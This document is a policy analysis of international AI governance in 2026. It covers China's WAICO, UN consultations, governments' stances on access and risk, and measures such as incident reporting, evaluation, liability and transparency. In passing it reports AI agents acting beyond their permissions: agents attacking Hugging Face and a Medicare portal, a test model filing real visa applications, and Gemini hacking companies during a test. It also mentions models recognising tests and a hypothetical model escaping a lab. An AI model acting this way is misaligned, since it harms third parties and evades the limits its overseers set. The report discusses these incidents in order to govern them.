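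It is still unclear what members will gain. India's World reports that WAICO will have a council and a secretariat, and will work on capacity-building, technical standards and open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. It also reports that he offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

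In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, Veronika Blablová says she thinks WAICO mostly brings together what China was already doing with individual countries. Speakers at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. Another suggestion at the discussion was that China has built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Some evidence supports this. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that its customers used Chinese models 78 per cent more than American ones in the last week of June.

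WAICO's founders also talk about safety. The agreement calls for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's aims. In a speech the day after the signing, Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to the ministry's published text. The Chinese government treats access and control as compatible, at least in its speeches. Blablová argues that WAICO goes further and treats safety itself as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them.

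### One consultation, two rankings

If the forum hypothesis is right, people who take part in a common process will move towards common priorities. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an early test. Six months of consultations before its first session in July 2026 produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, civil society and researchers, put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly.

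These groups were all responding to the same process, so differences between forums cannot explain why their answers diverged. The AI-economy hypothesis explains the divergence better. Most countries use AI systems from abroad, and a government that cannot train or test a model has an obvious reason to ask first for help doing so.

The rankings are weak evidence, however. They group all governments together, which could hide large differences between rich and poor countries. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative. "Safety" could also mean anything from protecting children to preventing loss of control, so the rankings don't show how anyone weighed near-term risks against long-term ones. Six months is also a short time for a new forum to change anyone's mind.

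Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw growing agreement on what the risks are, with separate forums increasingly listing the same ones: disrupted labour markets, biological threats, loss of personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. This counts against both the forum and the disagreement hypotheses, since the forums have no common authority and agreement on the risks has not produced one. But the participants partly credited two big scientific reports for this agreement, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel's. The two are hardly independent, since Yoshua Bengio led one and co-chaired the panel behind the other.

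### "Gatekeeping" and the price of a slowdown

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, many governments outside the West talked less about which risk was worst than about who would make the rules and who would get the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Congo's prime minister also linked AI infrastructure to the minerals it depends on, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection and said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have the chance to shape them.

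Figures in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) help explain these speeches. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. By the paper's count, 118 countries are also outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance.

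Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, addressed the conflict between access and long-term risk most directly. At the Security Council, he took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." A slowdown might leave a few countries and companies in control of the most capable models and of who else could use them.

In June the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to India's World. It lifted the controls once further safeguards were in place. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, have since wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. If friendly governments are nervous about losing access, Pakistan's concern is not just rhetoric against the West.

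Dar's position doesn't fit the disagreement hypothesis very well. Pakistan was worried about who would control the remedy. It did not deny that frontier AI is dangerous or say that present harms matter more. Better evidence about loss of control over AI would not ease that worry, but guaranteed access to models and some say over the rules might.

Other countries in a similar economic position drew quite different conclusions:

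- Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI and said it was long overdue.
- Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."
- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents.

None of the three countries has a leading developer of frontier models, yet one wants a treaty and another wants hardly any regulation. The AI-economy hypothesis can explain why so many governments ask for access. It is much less useful for predicting whether they will also ask for rules, which depends on their domestic politics and, in Milei's case, on a general distrust of state power.

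### Forum choice

Governments often choose the forum that favours their position. When they do, the forum reflects their priorities instead of creating them.

China, for example, co-chairs a Group of Friends at the UN with Zambia to promote capacity-building, and Basu reports that the group's core members introduced the Chinese resolution of 2024. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree common positions with its members and then take them to the UN, where developing countries have a majority. Guey and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, describing WAICO as more a caucus than a rival rule-book. Neither account shows that China can control how developing countries vote, and Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November over money for poorer countries.

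The United States has been choosing some forums and leaving others. Basu notes that it withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise around the start of 2026, while promoting American chips and models abroad. Other governments publicize the forums they started. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched, in her September speech and offered to host a summit.

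Smaller countries often join several forums at once. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American project on supply chains, in June 2026 and WAICO, a Chinese project on development, in July. In September its leader backed the Call for Control of frontier models, a Nordic project on the risk of losing control. India's World lists Kenya and South Africa among WAICO's founders, and both also supported the Call for Control.

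Kazakhstan's case gives the forum hypothesis some support. Its government endorsed three different agendas, depending on who had written the text. Someone who read only one of the documents would get a misleading idea of what Kazakhstan cares about. The themes of the AI summits change in the same way, because the host largely decides what the declaration is about.

*Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, observes that the G7, the G20, BRICS and others have all held meetings on different aspects of AI governance. It suggests that the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue could align these efforts. The Dialogue is not well equipped to do this. Camelli and de Mooij point out that governments designed it for exchanging views rather than negotiating, and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Such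 a forum may help governments understand one another, but it cannot make them choose between priorities.

### A quarrel inside countries and a law across them

None of the three hypotheses explains the 2023 quarrel over existential risk well. Its best-known participants were researchers and campaigners in the United States and Britain, who often lived under the same government and worked in the same industry. The argument is also older than most of the forums. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars dates from 2015, eight years before the first AI summit. The lack of an international body cannot have caused a dispute that began inside countries, and a country's place in the AI economy cannot explain why people in the same country took opposite sides. Bristow and colleagues say the two camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable systems are and whose interests come first, an explanation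 that doesn't depend on relations between states.

International forums could still have intensified the quarrel without having started it. A summit can cover only a few subjects, so the agenda at Bletchley gave people something concrete to argue over.

The EU's AI Act is evidence against the disagreement hypothesis in particular. The 27 member states addressed both biased hiring and loss of control in one law without first agreeing on which was worse. Evidently, governments can make common rules without agreeing on how to rank the risks.

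This might seem to support the forum hypothesis, because EU institutions, unlike global ones, can pass a law by majority and enforce it in court, so neither camp needed the other's consent for everything in the text. But South Korea's AI law and California's various laws also cover both kinds of risk, and a legislature with many constituents will often do something for each of them. The EU's example shows that a common body with real powers can accommodate both agendas, but it doesn't show that a UN discussion forum would do the same.

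The EU's compromise leaves out the third agenda, development. The AI Act scores zero for development on the index because the countries that wrote the law were not worried about being shut out of the technology. A global law would also have to include access, since most of the governments voting on it would ask for that first.

### How much each hypothesis explains

The AI-economy hypothesis best explains why some countries emphasise risk and others emphasise access. It fits the index, the consultation and most of the September speeches. It explains less well which countries accept common rules. The United States led the AI industry both when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and when it rejected global governance in 2026, so the change of government in Washington better explains that reversal. China also has leading AI companies, but it asks for more global governance.

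The forum hypothesis explains a smaller part of the rivalry between the agendas. Forums influence which priorities enter a declaration and which the public hears about, but governments mostly arrive with those priorities or choose a forum that already shares them.

The disagreement hypothesis is the weakest in its usual form. Governments created the UN Panel and the Dialogue by consensus while their priorities differed, and the United States objects to international authority, whatever risks it deals with. A narrower and more convincing version is that governments that don't trust one another to control a slowdown are unlikely to give any institution the power to order one.

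If forums such as WAICO last, they could start to shape their members' priorities as well as reflect them. An early sign would be WAICO's members arriving at the Global Dialogue's next session, in May 2027, with a joint position that goes beyond what they were already asking for separately.

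## Which measures would serve both agendas, and where do they conflict?

Incident reporting, independent evaluation, developer liability and transparency about models could each reduce the risks from both biased hiring tools and runaway agents, so a government could adopt them without deciding which danger is greater. Versions of each exist in 2026, though most cover one kind of harm better than the other.

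### Reporting a biased hiring tool

Suppose in March 2028 a bank with offices in four EU countries finds that its new recruitment software unlawfully rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. By then the EU's postponed duties on hiring tools should apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the software's supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities of each country where it happened. If the supplier also built the general-purpose model inside the software, the report goes to the EU's AI Office instead, as Orrick explains.

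The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of fundamental-rights law, including discrimination. It also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague.

The supplier normally has 15 days to report the incident after it or the bank becomes aware of it. The deadline is only two days for a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice in at least three member states, as here. The supplier must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the software in a way that could obscure the cause. This protects rejected applicants, because a quick repair could destroy evidence they need in court.

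The hardest part of reporting an incident is noticing it. Suppose that at one bank the tool accepts 10 of 50 qualified men and 6 of 50 qualified women. A gap of four people could easily be chance. If 100 banks get the same result, the tool has accepted 1,000 of 5,000 men and 600 of 5,000 women, which is almost certainly not chance. Often only the supplier could combine those figures, and a supplier that never looks may never have anything to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes letting the public report incidents too, but a single rejected applicant can't see the pattern either.

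### Reporting a runaway agent

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the rules for the most capable models work. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The AI Act requires the developer of such a model to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

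Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may escape the rule. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that the attack arguably falls outside the definition of a reportable incident, because it caused no death, injury or serious damage of the kinds listed. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it filed no formal report on an earlier one involving RubyGems, a public library of software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

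It is also unclear when a developer becomes "aware". OpenAI missed a warning sign in late May. A developer that reports every oddity will send in much that it doesn't yet understand, but one that waits until it has finished investigating may report too late. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

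California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, but Fischer and Presta note that their definition is essentially the same as California's. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). No federal law clearly requires such disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would cover reporting and independent evaluation, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.

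| | Biased hiring tool | Runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports in the EU | Supplier of the tool | Developer of the model |
| To whom | National authorities, or the AI Office if the supplier built the model | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days; 2 if widespread | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Why it counts as an incident | Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Disputed unless it causes harm that the Act lists |
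| When the EU duty applies | From December 2027 | Now |
| California's frontier law | No report | Report if loss of control causes death or injury |

### What should count as an incident?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes events that caused harm and near misses that could have. It would cover an agent that breaks into a computer without damaging anything, as well as a biased tool that a bank tests and rejects before it affects any applicants.

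Near misses can be informative. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. A rule that covers only incidents causing injury would miss this one, even though it shows how an agent behaves when something blocks its task.

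GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that developers be required to preserve specified data and that independent investigators examine the most serious cases. But a broad definition of what to report could overwhelm regulators, given that Anthropic's first filter flagged 9.2 million records in a single search. Nuclear regulators rank events on a seven-level scale to distinguish minor faults from major accidents. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) cites this scale as a model but warns that AI harms fit less neatly into categories.

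Companies may also hide mistakes if reporting them could lead to lawsuits. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would limit a company's legal exposure for what it reports. Similarly, American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations they report promptly. New York will exempt its AI incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This may encourage companies to be candid, but victims can't claim compensation for an incident they never hear about. Confidentiality is therefore easier to justify for near misses than for events that hurt someone.

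### Independent evaluation

An outside evaluator needs time with a model before release, a copy without the usual safeguards, records of what the agents did, and the right to publish without the company's approval. With that access, one team could test for both short-term and long-term risks. It could submit CVs that differ only in the applicant's name to check for bias, and give an agent a task with a forbidden shortcut to see whether the agent takes it.

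The AI Office can demand access to a model, while American evaluators mostly depend on voluntary agreements. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September, promising four layers of controls and audits. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, and several favoured continuous testing because models change.

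Testing for bias is also difficult because an evaluator may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The EU's Digital Omnibus lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. But Orrick notes that it doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

Evaluation will miss some dangers as long as models can recognise a test, and it can also cause incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and an outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Evaluators who work with dangerous models therefore need security standards and reporting duties of their own.

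### Liability

If developers must pay for the harm their systems cause, they have a reason to prevent failures that no regulator has thought of. Such a rule could apply equally to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and an agent that damages a hospital's computers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. But the directive would help little in either of the cases above. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim under it, so rejected applicants must rely on equality law. It also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it.

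American law has a different gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without permission, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent that acted alone. Victims can still try to sue for negligence under state law.

Liability works poorly for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of an accident that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million, so liability alone gives it too little reason to spend on prevention. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says he wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Mengesha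 suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if a warning sign they had named appeared and they failed to act. Both measures would put pressure on companies before a disaster, but they couldn't compensate anyone for an irreversible one.

### Transparency about models

Developers can publish what data they trained a model on, how they tested it, where it performs badly and what they would do if it became dangerous. A bank could then check whether anyone had tested the model on job applicants, and a foreign government could check whether anyone had tested it for loss of control. The EU and California already require some of this information, and from January large developers must register with New York and publish a safety framework.

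The companies still choose most of the tests and write most of the descriptions. Publishing at release can also be too late, since OpenAI said a model it used only internally was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. California does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Hugging Face's Clément Delangue wants companies to share full agent records, which would help investigators reconstruct a break-in or find out why a hiring agent rejected someone. But the records may contain personal data or usable hacking methods, so publishing all of them would be unwise. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only evaluators and institutions.

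### Where the agendas conflict

Some measures reduce one kind of risk but increase the other. Openly downloadable models are probably the clearest example. Researchers can examine them for bias without the developer's permission, and poorer countries can adapt them to local languages. But nobody can recall a downloaded model or monitor how people use it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapted its strategy as it spread. Delangue told the Security Council that open models help distribute power, though his company also makes its money from them. A reasonable compromise would let developers release most models openly but require tests before they release any that might help people cause mass harm.

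The same worm illustrates a problem with rules based on computing power. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it misses small models that run on an ordinary computer, and it would also miss most hiring tools. The thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Computing power is a convenient way to find the models that need the closest inspection, but regulators also need rules based on what a system does.

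At the Security Council, Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before release. Aguirre would require a licence even before development. Either requirement could entrench large firms. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Bengio also named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A licence that applies only to the most dangerous capabilities would exclude fewer competitors, but a small firm that reached those capabilities would still need one.

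Slowing development creates a similar difficulty for countries. Bengio told the Council that companies are choosing to race and could slow down. Pausing frontier development would give everyone more time to build safeguards, and poorer countries might catch up in the meantime. But it could leave today's leaders in control of the best models, as Pakistan's foreign minister feared. Governments could ease that conflict by combining limits on new frontier models with guaranteed access to existing ones, though the countries that own the models would have to agree.

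All of this requires staff. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office must therefore deal with some cases of everyday harm as well as with escaping agents, and the time inspectors spend on one leaves less for the other. Orrick reports that the office can recover its costs when it establishes a violation, but it still needs money to pay investigators before then.

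### Agreements that don't need every country

Few governments would oppose a narrow agreement like the ban Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the weapons themselves since 1975, but it has no inspectors. A new agreement would therefore achieve the most if it required companies to test their models and prevent them from giving dangerous help. It would not address biased hiring, and it might not stop someone who runs an open model at home.

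Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked for common testing standards. Xinhua reports that Altman also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats, while Amodei wanted incidents that matter for global security to be reported. Their companies would benefit from a single set of tests that they can afford and help write. Companies that keep their models closed can also block dangerous requests more easily than rivals whose models anyone can download and alter.

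That is a reason to examine the details of the proposals, but not to reject them, since Bengio and Delangue asked for some of the same things. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He has an interest too, though not the same financial one, because he founded a non-profit that works on such designs.

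Groups of willing states could go further by recognising one another's tests. An evaluator in Singapore might measure how often a model takes forbidden shortcuts, and Britain and Canada could accept the result without repeating the work. For bias, states could accept the same measurements but set their own limits, because they disagree about which kind of fairness matters most. But companies would look for the most lenient tester, so participating states would have to inspect one another's testing laboratories.

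Faveri, Shank and colleagues call this kind of deliberate consistency between countries' rules regulatory interoperability in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025). They want certification to connect different legal systems and recommend agreeing on definitions and measurements early. One of their case studies is nanomaterials, for which the EU adopted a definition in 2011 before laboratories could reliably check whether many materials met it. Regulators could likewise define "AI incident" before they have reliable ways to check whether an event qualifies. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and large international companies benefit from simpler rules, but so do regulators who want to compare evidence.

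Technical standards are the least political route, though not free of politics. European bodies have approved the first of a set of standards to support the AI Act, and the Commission must now request standards that cover the Act and existing product laws together. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, so there are plenty of standards but too little agreement on which to use. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which participants thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

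Mengesha's proposal covers what to do after prevention fails. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Companies, cloud providers and governments would then file plans listing what would trigger a response and what they would do. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Each participant pays for its own preparations while everyone benefits, so many will be tempted to do too little. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. Published plans wouldn't remove that uncertainty, but they would show each participant what the others intended to do.

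### Can a coalition work without the leading powers?

A coalition without the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could make rules mainly for countries that don't build frontier models. Tanner and colleagues also report a worry that the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO will divide the two powers further.

A coalition can set conditions for selling to its members, wherever the seller is based. The EU already does this, and Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the product, but companies would find it harder to ignore a group with many customers. This leverage is strongest for products such as hiring tools and much weaker for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. The American government could also retaliate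 or restrict exports.

Mengesha argues that such arrangements should be compared with uncoordinated responses, not with a guarantee of safety. By that standard, a coalition can help with incidents, because its members include countries whose computers the agents attack. Australia could agree with its partners on what a developer must tell a victim's government, and how soon, and make that a condition of doing business in Australia. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which one speaker thought the UN could coordinate such efforts rather than create new frameworks.

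The leading powers would still have to work together on some problems. Participants in the same discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much without US-China cooperation on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. A coalition could develop a definition of an incident and a severity scale for use in the planned US-China channel, but it couldn't make either government adopt them.
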